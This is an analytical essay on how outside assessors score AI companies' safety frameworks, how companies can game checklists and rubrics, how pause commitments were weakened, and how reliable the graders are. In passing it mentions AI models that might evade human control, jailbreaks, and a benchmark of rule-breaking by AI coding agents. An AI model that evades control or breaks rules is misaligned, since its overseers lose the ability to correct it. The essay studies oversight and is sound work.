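Bare mentions are also the easiest points to earn on the graded scale. The second company would gain eight points overall by adding eight short sentences. Raising its two developed criteria from 50% to 75% would take far more work and add only five points. A document that did nothing more than mention each of SaferAI's 65 criteria once would score 10%, the same as Naver and higher than Cohere.

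SaferAI weights subjects unequally, so improving on some raises a company's total score more than improving on others. Amazon scored no more than 10% for explaining why its framework leaves out certain risks. Raising that score to 75% would add at least 3.25 points to its total, while a perfect halting policy would add only 2.4, so a company that cared only about its score would write the explanation first.

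SaferAI counts only the better-scoring of two routes, which creates another odd incentive. If Amazon also hired outsiders to verify its security, its result would not improve until its score for outside verification passed the 74% it already has for describing and justifying its own measures.

### Sums, products and minimums

The aggregation rule also affects where a developer should spend its time. Suppose a grader gives one framework A, A and D for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, and gives another three Bs. With an A worth 4 and a D worth 1, three simple rules give these results:

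| Rule | Grades 4, 4, 1 | Grades 3, 3, 3 | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| Product | 16 | 27 | Three Bs |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 | Three Bs |

Under a sum, a strength fully offsets a weakness, and raising any grade by one step adds the same amount to the score. Under a product, improving the weakest area helps most. Raising the first framework's D to a C would double its score to 32. Under a minimum, the score rises only if the weakest area improves. That can be discouraging, because the company with three Bs would have to improve all three grades before its score rose.

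The choice between an average and a minimum also affects real results. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index averages each company's grades in six domains, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps offset its D+ for existential safety. If the institute had used the lowest domain grade in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI would have received a D+, Google DeepMind a D and the other six companies an F. Using the lowest grade exposes serious weaknesses but discards a lot of information. For example, Meta would have tied with Mistral, even though Meta has a framework and Mistral doesn't.

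Readers may combine separate grades even when the graders do not, so *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests a possible formula in a footnote:

(weight 1 × effectiveness) × (weight 2 × adherence) × (weight 3 × assurance)

The footnote is meant to discourage low grades and to let some categories count for more. Multiplication achieves the first aim. If an F counts as zero, a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for the other five criteria has a plain average of 2.86, almost a B. Its effectiveness score is zero, so the product is also zero, which is a much better score for a plan that would not work.

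The weights do not achieve the second aim. The formula can be rearranged as:

(weight 1 × weight 2 × weight 3) × (effectiveness × adherence × assurance)

Positive weights can never change the ranking because they multiply every framework's score by the same constant. The two frameworks in the table score 80 and 135 whether effectiveness or assurance has a weight of 5, with all other weights at 1.

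The grader could solve this with exponents. Squaring effectiveness and adherence but leaving assurance alone gives the first framework 4² × 4² × 1 = 256 and the second 3² × 3² × 3 = 243, which reverses their order. The grader would still have to justify the exponents and the decision to count an F as zero, which gives a framework with two As and an F the same score as one with three Fs.

It is also doubtful that assurance belongs in the product. A framework needs both effectiveness and adherence to keep risk down, so multiplying them makes sense. But a company that scores badly on assurance because it is secretive might still manage its risks well. Graders could report assurance separately, as a guide to how far readers should trust the other two grades.

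Reviewers for the AI Safety Index choose their own weights within a domain, so a developer cannot calculate how much an extra hour of work would raise its grade. This makes it harder for the developer to tailor what it writes to the grade.

### Conformity and documentation

A checklist built from existing frameworks rewards companies for resembling one another. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals against which it will grade its own progress. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that no other frontier company gives such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. Neither the reports nor the roadmap could have raised Anthropic's result on METR's checklist, because the company already had all nine elements.

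Such a checklist can also miss the removal of a practice. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a workstream for identifying new categories of risk. METR's list has no element for this, so OpenAI lost no mark when it later removed the workstream. Stelling and colleagues did grade frameworks on finding unknown risks. Nine of the twelve scored 0%, and none scored above 10%.

Graded rubrics favour companies that document their work. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but a thin framework could score below one with weaker practices and clearer documents. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their promises to the White House, note that companies control their scores by deciding what to publish. This favours developers that can afford a large policy staff.

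Stelling and colleagues reply that they chose practices they believe companies should document publicly. A low score then means that the framework, taken at face value, describes inadequate risk management. This is a good reason to use the score to judge the document, but the score still doesn't measure how safely the company works.

### Candour and the assessor's own views

Some companies lose points for admitting what they do not know. Google DeepMind wrote that its thresholds for misalignment were "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and that it therefore attached no criteria for acceptable risk to them. Stelling and colleagues cite this passage to explain Google's score of 10% for defining how much risk it will accept. The score is correct under the criterion, since Google set no limit, but a company that invented a limit with no good basis could have scored higher.

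SaferAI sometimes rewards candour. On one criterion, Google received 50%, the highest score of the twelve companies, for acknowledging that its safeguards against loss of control depend on assumptions about the model. Ten companies scored 10% or less.

Williams and Freund raise a related problem with Anthropic's old framework. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. Williams and Freund were unhappy at first that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, but concluded that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. A grader who gives points for firm promises may push companies to make promises they would not keep instead of being honest about their constraints.

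Rubrics also contain the assessor's view of good practice. Cohere says it leaves out nuclear, radiological and autonomy risks because research on them is methodologically immature. It still scored no more than 10% for justifying what it excludes, so the scorers evidently found the explanation weak. Many safety researchers would agree with the scorers, but the low score reflects a judgement about the risks themselves.

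In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Mistral argued that the AI Safety Index penalises it for publishing its models' weights so that customers can add their own safety controls. The objection has some merit for criteria that assume a developer controls every use of its model. But it does not explain Mistral's F for safety frameworks, since a company that releases its weights can still publish a framework.

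A good reply to the worry about candour is that firm public wording is part of what a framework is for. Before a risk appears, a framework sets out what the company will do, so that staff, regulators and the public can examine the plan while there is time to change it. If the company writes only that it "may" act, nobody can tell whether the plan is adequate.

The weight this reply deserves depends on the framework's purpose. Stelling and colleagues distinguish between frameworks that help a company learn and those that let outsiders hold it to account. Flexible wording suits an internal working document but is harder to excuse in a framework that legislators rely on, as they do in California, where a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. These fines discourage companies from using firm wording, because a sentence that raises a company's score may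 also increase its legal risk.

A company can make a firm commitment and admit uncertainty in the same passage. It could write, "We are unsure that this threshold is in the right place. Until we publish a better one, we will treat every model that crosses it as dangerous." A good rubric would give full credit for the commitment without deducting points for the doubt.

### The race to the top

Many assessors hope that public grades will lead companies to compete on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) gave "incentivize responsible AI development" as an aim, and the GovAI paper hopes for a "race to the top". The argument needs five premises:

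1. Developers care about their grades.
2. The people whose opinions matter to developers regard the graders as fair.
3. Developers respond to a poor grade by improving the substance of their frameworks.
4. When one developer improves, its rivals try to catch up.
5. Better frameworks lead to safer conduct.

There is some sign that developers care. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He noted that more than half of them answered the latest survey, up from little or no interest at first. But xAI failed to answer for the first time since the index began, and answering a survey is much easier than changing a framework.

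Stelling and colleagues write that research suggests AI developers often respond to public evaluation, but none of the four works they cite is about AI developers. Three are about corporate reputation or the shaming of corporate offenders. The fourth is a 1997 study of contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren, which they presumably cited by mistake.

The fairness of the grades is open to dispute. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. This doesn't make their grades wrong, but it gives companies an easy way to dismiss a poor grade. A company can also quote whichever assessor rates it highest.

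The scoring rules cast doubt on the third premise, because a developer can often raise its score by adding a few sentences without changing anything of substance.

Developers watch their rivals. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that some companies later introduced similar filters for biological weapons. It attributes these changes to its own example and does not mention grades. In its current framework, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and the cost is comparable. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a race to the top.

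But watching rivals can also weaken standards across the industry if each company is allowed to relax its own when another does. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A reviewer for the AI Safety Index complained that developers need not apply their frameworks strictly "when competitors do not apply similar practices".

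Anthropic offers its own experience as evidence for the last premise. It says it developed increasingly accurate filters for dangerous chemical and biological content to comply with its framework. This account is self-reported, but it suggests that a specific written requirement can change what engineers build.

### Changes after an assessment

The clearest published case of a developer changing its framework after outside criticism is minor. On 2 April 2026, Anthropic revised two passages because "readers noted" that the language could be clearer. The first defined a threshold as AI doubling the rate of progress, which could have meant progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The second now states more clearly that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers a pause appropriate. Anthropic says that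 neither change significantly altered the policy's substance.

It does not identify the readers. Williams and Freund had said it was unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not meet its own commitments, and the new wording still leaves that open. The episode is better evidence for the value of written comments than of grades.

Meta's 2026 revision is a more ambiguous case. In December 2025, the index's reviewers criticised Meta's previous framework for narrow coverage and an unclear process for halting development. Meta published a new framework in April, and in July the institute credited it with provisions on loss of control. Those provisions are consistent with a response to the criticism of narrow coverage, but Meta also removed its statement that it would "stop development", which weakened its position on halting. Approaching legal deadlines may also have prompted the revision,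 and nothing in the public record links it to the grade.

Two other revisions count against the argument because they suggest that the companies weren't trying to improve their ratings. SaferAI published ratings in July 2025, and xAI and Google DeepMind released new frameworks in August and September. Both companies then lost points on several criteria. xAI's draft said it would notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances, but the final version said only that it "may notify" them. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

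The trend in grades gives little support either. Of the eight companies in both the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, seven received lower overall scores the second time, although the top three fell by less than 0.1 on a scale where an A is worth 4. Only Meta's score rose, from 1.10 to 1.32. The institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so the editions are not perfectly comparable.

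Grades for the frameworks alone were more mixed. Anthropic rose from C+ to B- and Meta from D+ to C-, while Google fell from C+ to C. xAI fell from D+ to D even though both grades were based mainly on its August 2025 framework. Since xAI's grade moved one step without a new framework, the one-step gains by Anthropic and Meta are weak evidence of improvement.

Researchers could test the argument more directly using Stelling and colleagues' published suggestions for improvement, which cover all 780 combinations of company and criterion. When a company next revises its framework, they could count how many of the suggestions it adopted and compare the timing with that of new laws and rivals' revisions. Developers could make this much easier by recording in their change logs which criticism prompted each change.

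## How developers can game each method

When a developer revises its framework, outsiders can usually establish what changed, and they can judge whether a passage earned more credit than it deserved. It is much harder to show that the developer wrote the passage to raise its score, because a published framework doesn't record its drafters' intentions.

Two events at Anthropic in May 2025 illustrate the difficulty. On May 14, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, part of a set of stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to stop, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

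The wording and dates of Anthropic's change fit two explanations. Anthropic may have weakened its security requirement because it would soon have to meet it. Anthropic's own explanation was that people seeking a chemical or biological weapon are more likely to trick a released model into helping than to obtain a stolen one, which is a reasonable argument. METR's mark for model weight security would have been the same before and after the change. A passage that earns easy credit therefore reveals a weakness in the assessment, but it is poor evidence that the company meant to exploit it.

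### Cheap ways to pass a checklist

A company may get credit on a checklist just by mentioning a subject. Suppose a checklist asks whether companies look for unidentified risks. NVIDIA writes that it may test for "emerging risks", and Amazon and G42 suggest that red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, could reveal new risks. A generous assessor might mark the element as present in all three frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues looked for an actual process and found none.

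A company can also promise to do the work later. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to "develop plans" to audit its security programme, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" to models that might evade human control. Both statements may honestly describe unfinished work. But if a promise has no date or triggering event, outsiders can't say that the company is late.

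Developers can drop commitments, even those with deadlines. Anthropic had committed to having evaluations for the next safety level ready by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025, and its change log explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". In February 2026, Anthropic stopped listing the controls that future levels would require because it had found such lists "overly rigid". Williams and Freund point out that it had never clearly defined the standards for the level above ASL-3. An assessor who gave credit for the promised detail in 2023 would have credited work that Anthropic later abandoned.

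*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of the 2025 version, described OpenAI's responses to the Critical thresholds as "not yet specified", and they stayed unspecified until Astra approached one of those thresholds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company kept advanced frontier training on pause and described its framework as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. So OpenAI acted cautiously even though its framework had not specified a response.

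Discretionary language matters most where decisions are made. G42 seeks outside advice on its assessments "as deemed appropriate", which weakens one source of information. OpenAI states that its leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". This affects every earlier step, because leadership can proceed even if the Safety Advisory Group objects. An assessor searching for "may" and "as appropriate" would miss that statement. A framework could at least limit which risks leadership may accept.

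Finally, a company can present a document it wrote for another purpose as the safety framework it promised. METR's index of published policies contains two possible cases, both from companies that signed the Seoul commitments. METR notes that IBM summarised its existing governance practices "without publishing a safety framework for managing severe AI risks", and that Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI.

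METR's note on IBM doesn't say whether the company presented the summary as its promised framework. If it did, this would be a clear example of the tactic. If IBM published the summary without mentioning the commitment, it simply missed the deadline. Samsung's document, by contrast, has the right name, so an assessor who checked only titles would count it. But it covers AI that runs on phones and other devices, which may have little to do with the highly capable models that the Seoul commitments cover. Samsung could reasonably reply that it had no such models to write about.

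METR was probably right to leave both documents out of its count of twelve, but it does not state the rule it used, and it did count Cohere's framework, which focuses on risks to business customers. A simple rule would be to count a document only if it names at least one severe risk and commits the company to a response when a model poses that risk. IBM's summary, as METR describes it, would fail this test, and Cohere's framework would be a borderline case.

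### Keeping a halting condition while weakening it

A company can also keep an element but reduce what it requires. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". The table applies two presence tests to the later wording. The generous test accepts any passage from which a reader could infer that the company would stop, while the strict test requires a trigger and a promise to stop.

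| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Generous test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025: will pause training until the required security is in place | February 2026: will delay if it is clearly in the lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards | Passes | Passes |
| OpenAI | 2023: no further development of a model whose risk is still critical after safeguards | 2025: will halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system | Passes | Passes |
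| Google DeepMind | 2024: "would" pause in some circumstances | Versions 3.0 and 3.1: no commitment to pause | Passes, since METR marked version 3.0 | Fails |
| Meta | 2025: will "stop development" if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | April 2026: refers to a table of measures and omits those words | Probably passes | Probably fails |

The strict test detects the changes at Google DeepMind and probably Meta, which have dropped the promise. It misses the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI, which still make firm promises but have added conditions about their rivals.

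In its old text, Anthropic promised to "pause training until" it had met the ASL-3 security standard if a model in training became as capable as one that needed that standard. It also promised to withdraw a deployed model if no interim measure could make the model safe enough, and to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them. It expected to need these steps only rarely.

Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to delaying development and deployment in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and Anthropic will delay until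 its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. The delay commitments are also limited to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. They would not apply to a less capable model that could still help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic does promise to maintain its existing protections against that threat whatever its rivals do.

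Anthropic gives several reasons for the change besides the danger of leaving the field to less careful developers. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly passing them, so its evidence was too weak to persuade others to act. It also believed it could not meet some of the higher requirements alone, and cited a RAND report describing the strongest security level as "currently not possible". According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

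Anthropic says it also rejected the option of defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, because it thought this would "undermine the intended spirit" of the policy. This would have been a near-perfect way to game a checklist, since the wording of the halting condition could have stayed the same while the standard behind it became trivial. Anthropic deserves some credit for weakening its promise openly instead.

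Commentators disagree about how much it weakened. Williams and Freund point to a footnote in the old policy that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. On their reading, the main change is that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it might relax, and now starts with weaker ones that it might strengthen. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. In the policy's July 2026 version, Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but this wording does not commit it to pausing.

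OpenAI states a firm commitment in one place and an exception to it in another. It writes that "we do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. But it also says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That line drew criticism when Fortune (2025) covered the update. OpenAI's conditions for an adjustment include first confirming that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledging the adjustment. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the whole revision as an improvement, with a sharper focus on the most important risks and stronger requirements for reducing them.

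Google DeepMind wrote in 2025, before it dropped its pledge altogether, that it might follow its protocols only if others adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society when only one developer uses them. According to Semafor, its chief executive has since suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Google could have addressed both of these arguments against pausing alone by keeping a conditional pledge, as Anthropic did.

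Meta's reason for dropping "stop development" is unclear. The drafters may have wanted more freedom, or they may have moved the details into a table and accidentally left out an important phrase. Meta could clarify this in one sentence.

An assessor could detect changes like Anthropic's and OpenAI's by asking whether the company could proceed with a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready without breaking its commitments. Both companies now can, in some circumstances. Anthropic's old policy also allowed this through the escape clause, but the clause was in a footnote that an assessor using a checklist had no reason to read.

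### Writing for the graders

Stelling and colleagues publish their criteria, weights and suggestions, which gives a company that wants a higher percentage something close to an answer key. Most of the suggestions would improve a framework if the company carried them out, but a company can follow some of them by changing its framework's wording without changing what it does.

One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, with deaths or economic damage as suggested measures. xAI scored 50%, partly for giving a figure of "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages". Any company could easily copy that figure. Another criterion tests whether the figure affects any decision, by requiring companies to show that their thresholds and safeguards keep risk below the stated limit. Half the companies scored 10% or less on that criterion, and none scored above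 50%.

Companies can game numerical safeguard standards similarly. A company could promise that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) will succeed, and then hire unskilled attackers to test the safeguards.

Detail can raise a company's score even when it doesn't commit the company to anything. OpenAI lists "potential safeguards" for models at its High threshold, and Google DeepMind describes measures that its response "may include", but neither commits to using those particular measures. Both scored 50% for defining their safeguards against misuse, the same as Anthropic and G42. xAI scored 50% for its incident procedures because it describes them in some detail, although each step is optional.

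A better rubric would score detail and firmness separately and use the lower score. OpenAI's list would then get credit for detail only once the company committed to using it or something at least as strong. Engineers could still replace a safeguard when they found a better one.

The opposite tactic is to promise a lot. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public assessment may encourage strong commitments "made primarily for reputational benefit". NVIDIA scored 75% for practices such as regular safety drills while it had no frontier models in development. It may well run the drills, but the score doesn't depend on whether it does. Larger developers can also fail to keep their commitments, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a promised model card.

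Firm wording can also hide very different intentions. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic could have kept its pause commitment either by pausing or by using the escape clause to go ahead. A rubric that rewards firm wording would give the commitment the same score whichever the company intended, at least until the company faced the decision.

### Advisers, signatures and easy credit

Assessors sometimes help write the documents they assess. SaferAI discloses in two footnotes that it "contributed to the process of writing" G42's framework, and ranks that framework third of twelve, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's. This is a conflict of interest because SaferAI's advice looks better if G42 scores well.

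G42's high scores are not proof of bias. It scored 90% on at least five criteria, including external audits and its management risk committee, and Stelling and colleagues quote the passages that earned those marks. G42's text does describe the risk committee, listing its four members by job title. G42 also scored only 17% for risk identification and 18% for risk analysis and evaluation, which simple favouritism can't easily explain. The scorers also criticised G42 for leaving outside advice to its own discretion.

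Even if every score were accurate, a company that takes advice from its assessor would learn which practices the assessor values and how to describe them. Its score may then rise faster than its safety, compared with a company that had to guess. Several researchers reviewed all the scores, but SaferAI organised the whole exercise, so the best remedy would be for people outside SaferAI to score G42's framework without seeing the published result.

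METR could face the same conflict, because it offers to support companies working on safety policies. Assessors should publish, alongside their results, a list of the companies they have advised and what the advice covered. Barring assessors from advising companies would be too strict, since few people know this subject well and companies need their help.

Four of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index had no framework, but the institute reports that they received some credit in that category for "signing" relevant safety commitments, which requires even less work. One reviewer dismissed the commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The credit was small, since none of the four got more than a D-.

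Giving companies credit in the framework category for signing the Seoul commitments is odd, especially for Mistral and Z.ai. Both signed (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu AI) and then missed the deadline for publishing a framework, so the credit rewards them for a promise they broke. The index also has a separate indicator on the Seoul commitments under information sharing, so the same signature could help a company twice. A fairer rule would give no credit for a signature once the deadline has passed.

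### Testing the remedies

Quoting the evidence for every score is the most useful safeguard, and METR and SaferAI already do it. Quotations make bare mentions easy to spot because readers can see how little the company wrote. They work less well when the company qualifies a commitment elsewhere in the document. For example, an accurate quotation of OpenAI's halting condition leaves out the leadership's power to accept remaining risks and the clause about competitors. Assessors should quote the strongest passage for each element and the most important exception to it.

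Change logs help track revisions only if companies record the changes that matter. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without a clear justification, and praised Anthropic for explaining version 3.0 at length. Anthropic's log has nonetheless been most detailed for its smaller revisions. The July 2026 entry lists and explains five changes, including one that reduces the number of employees who see fully unredacted Risk Reports. The version 3.0 entry calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to an announcement.

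That announcement discusses the old policy's problems frankly but never mentions pausing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, addressed pausing in a separate post, quoted by Williams and Freund, that called the move away from implied pause commitments "the biggest change". Someone who read only the official log and announcement could have missed it. Assessors therefore need to keep their own copies of old versions and compare them element by element. Doing this for twelve companies is a modest amount of work, and it would have revealed all four changes to halting conditions.

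A strict presence test removes most of the credit for bare mentions, undated promises and optional steps, but companies can learn to write sentences that pass it. Anthropic's new halting condition has a trigger and the word "will", yet it still allows the company to proceed in the circumstances that worry critics most. The test needs a second part that records what each promise depends on. This part shouldn't treat every condition as a defect, because a conditional promise such as "we will stop unless an outside auditor approves the safeguards" may be a very good rule.

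When the weights are undisclosed, as with the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, a company can't tell which sentence would raise its score most. But it can still see the four indicators and write more about each, which is likely to help whatever the weights are. Readers can't check whether a vital commitment counted for anything, so secrecy hinders them more than it hinders a company with a good policy team. Changing the weights each time would also make a company's progress hard to follow, which is why SaferAI keeps its method fixed.

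A cap limits the overall score when a framework fails on something vital. Suppose SaferAI capped the overall score at 20% for any framework that scored below 50% for its halting policy. Only G42's score would change, falling from 24% to 20%, and Meta would take third place.

The cap would rightly stop good governance from making up for a weak halting policy, but companies would also know exactly which sentence to improve. xAI scored 50% for writing that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, so G42 could copy that wording and probably recover its place. A cap works only if its criterion is very hard to satisfy with words alone. For halting, the minimum should include a trigger that outsiders can recognise and a promise that still holds if a rival behaves badly.

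### Fines that discourage firm promises

California's SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid the specific promises that earn high rubric scores, because those are also the easiest to break in a way that a court could recognise. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the developers that the law covers, but a public finding that a company broke its own safety rules could cost it more in lawsuits and lost customers. Stelling and colleagues also note that it "remains legally unclear" what counts as a violation, and such uncertainty tends to make cautious drafters more cautious. They respond to the worry about liability by arguing that exposure to it is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. That is a fair reply for promises a company has already made, but it gives the company no reason to make new ones.

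Companies can reduce the tension by keeping separate legal and voluntary documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A company can have innocent reasons for this, since a legal document has to follow the law's definitions and the company may want to do more than the law requires. But it could also exploit the separation by putting its most impressive promises in the voluntary document, where graders will reward them, and keeping the legal one as vague as the law permits. It might then face no fine for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

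SB 53 makes it harder for developers to weaken their commitments quietly, because they must publicly justify material changes to the frameworks the law requires. Changes like those xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025 would now need an explanation if they affected a required framework. No similar rule covers purely voluntary frameworks. Assessors could show which commitments are enforceable by reading both documents and marking whether each commitment they credit also appears in the legally required one.

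## Whether assessors agree and whether scores predict conduct

An assessment method is reliable if another assessor using it on the same framework would give about the same score. It is valid if the score tracks what readers want to know, such as whether a framework is well designed or whether the company will follow it. A reliable method can still be invalid. For example, two people who scored frameworks by page count would agree almost perfectly, but a longer framework isn't necessarily safer. If assessors give the same framework widely different scores, at least some of those scores must be wrong.

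### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of decisions on which two assessors match. This flatters them, because two people marking at random would also match some of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by AI coding agents, gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each assessor gives each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

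Suppose two assessors mark the same twelve frameworks for two elements, with these invented results:

| | Condition for halting development | Intention to update |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark it present | 6 | 10 |
| Only the first assessor does | 2 | 1 |
| Only the second assessor does | 1 | 1 |
| Neither does | 3 | 0 |
| Observed agreement | 75% | 83% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 53% | 85% |
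| Kappa | 0.47 | −0.09 |

On halting, the first assessor says yes for eight of the 12 frameworks and the second says yes for seven. By chance, they would both say yes in 8/12 × 7/12 of cases and both say no in 4/12 × 5/12, for a total of 53%. They actually agree in 75% of cases, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.47.

The assessors agree more often on the updating element, but their kappa is below zero, which means they agree less than expected by chance. Nearly every framework contains the element, so two people who each ticked eleven of twelve boxes at random would agree 85% of the time. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* had the same problem. When Gemini-3-Flash, a language model, judged the agents' behaviour, its kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation and −0.01 for another that rarely occurred.

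METR found three of its nine elements in all twelve frameworks. If a second assessor agreed with all of those marks, kappa would be undefined for these three elements, because its formula would divide zero by zero. A reliability study of METR's checklist should therefore report raw agreement alongside kappa and focus on elements where the marks vary, such as halting.

Graded rubrics need a different statistic, because unweighted kappa counts a B against a C as the same disagreement as an A against an F. Researchers can use a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, or an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between the things rated with the differences between raters. Ordinary correlation can mislead, because if one grader is always exactly a grade harsher than another, their grades have a correlation of 1 but never match. That hardly matters for a ranking,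 but it would matter a great deal if a regulator required every company to earn at least a B.

### What the assessors of frameworks report

At SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores for three of the four dimensions, and a second gave those for risk governance. Two more researchers then reviewed every score, and the team made revisions until "disagreements were minimal", according to Stelling and colleagues. This process should catch slips and uneven treatment of companies, but it doesn't measure reliability, because the reviewers were checking existing scores and reasons. To measure reliability, someone would have to score the frameworks again without seeing the first results. Stelling and colleagues give no agreement statistic when describing the process.

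The division of labour also complicates the finding that the peer ceiling is much higher for governance than for the other dimensions, because a more generous governance scorer could have produced part of the gap. The reviewers checked for consistency between companies, which would not necessarily remove a difference between dimensions. But the medians for the four dimensions are close together, so any difference in generosity was probably small.

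Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp, and the GovAI paper gives a similar warning about grades C and D. A single disagreement there makes little difference to a company's total, and random errors across 65 criteria mostly cancel out. But if a second scorer consistently chose 50% instead of 25% on criteria worth a third of the total weight, the company's overall score would rise by about eight points, a large change when the median framework scores only 18%.

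Because SaferAI published its reasons, a proper check would take fairly little work. Another team could score a random 78 of the 780 company-criterion pairs. The team should search the frameworks itself rather than rely on SaferAI's quotations, because choosing the relevant passage is part of the judgement.

The Future of Life Institute already has several independent grades for each company in its AI Safety Index, so it could calculate how closely the reviewers agree. However, it publishes only the averages, and its methodology gives no measure of how much the reviewers differed. It does acknowledge a tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping the panel consistent.

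The spread of reviewers' grades matters because the leading companies' grades are close. In summer 2026, the framework grades of OpenAI and Google DeepMind were about 0.3 apart on the institute's scale. Suppose the reviewers' grades for one company had a standard deviation of 0.7, about two thirds of a letter. Even if all seven reviewers had graded the frameworks, the standard error of the average would be about 0.26, nearly as large as the gap between the two companies. The ranking could still be sound, because a reviewer who is harsh to everyone lowers all the averages together, but readers can't check this without each reviewer's grades.

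The institute could publish a standard deviation for each grade without revealing who gave which score. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggests reporting the variance alongside the graders' reasons and main uncertainties, since disagreement may point to an ambiguity in the framework. If the panel is evenly split on whether a company has promised to halt, the company should probably clarify the wording.

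Assessors can also find errors by asking the companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on what they disclose, sent each company its initial scores and discussed its response before finalizing them. Most changes at that stage came from the companies' responses, and a few came from applying a criterion more evenly across companies. But a company has little reason to report a score that is too high, so this process mainly corrects scores that are too low.

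### Language models as extra assessors

Language models could make repeat scoring much cheaper. Nobody appears to have published a test of how well they grade safety frameworks, but *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, reports a similar experiment. Five language models compared the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda with each of nine other AI safety policy documents, mostly from governments and international bodies. The models rated how similar each pair was on 15 topics, from 0 (mostly different) to 5 (nearly identical).

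Three AI safety researchers rated two of the pairs by hand. Their scores on a topic generally had a standard deviation of no more than one point. The models' scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points. On the GovAI rubric, which also has six levels, an error of that size would mean confusing a B with a C or a D.

The experiment probably made agreement look easier than it would be in practice. The raters all worked from relevant passages that a single model had already extracted and sorted by topic. The researchers also saw model-written summaries before giving their scores. An assessor of safety frameworks has to find the relevant passages first and may miss an important footnote.

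Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models because their results depended heavily on which one they used. Combining models would reduce the effect of biases specific to one model, but not of a bias they all share, such as one toward long, confident prose. The five models they used were also far from the strongest available by late 2026, so newer ones may do better. Models have improved at related work before. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 agreed best with human raters of text, with a kappa of only 0.44.

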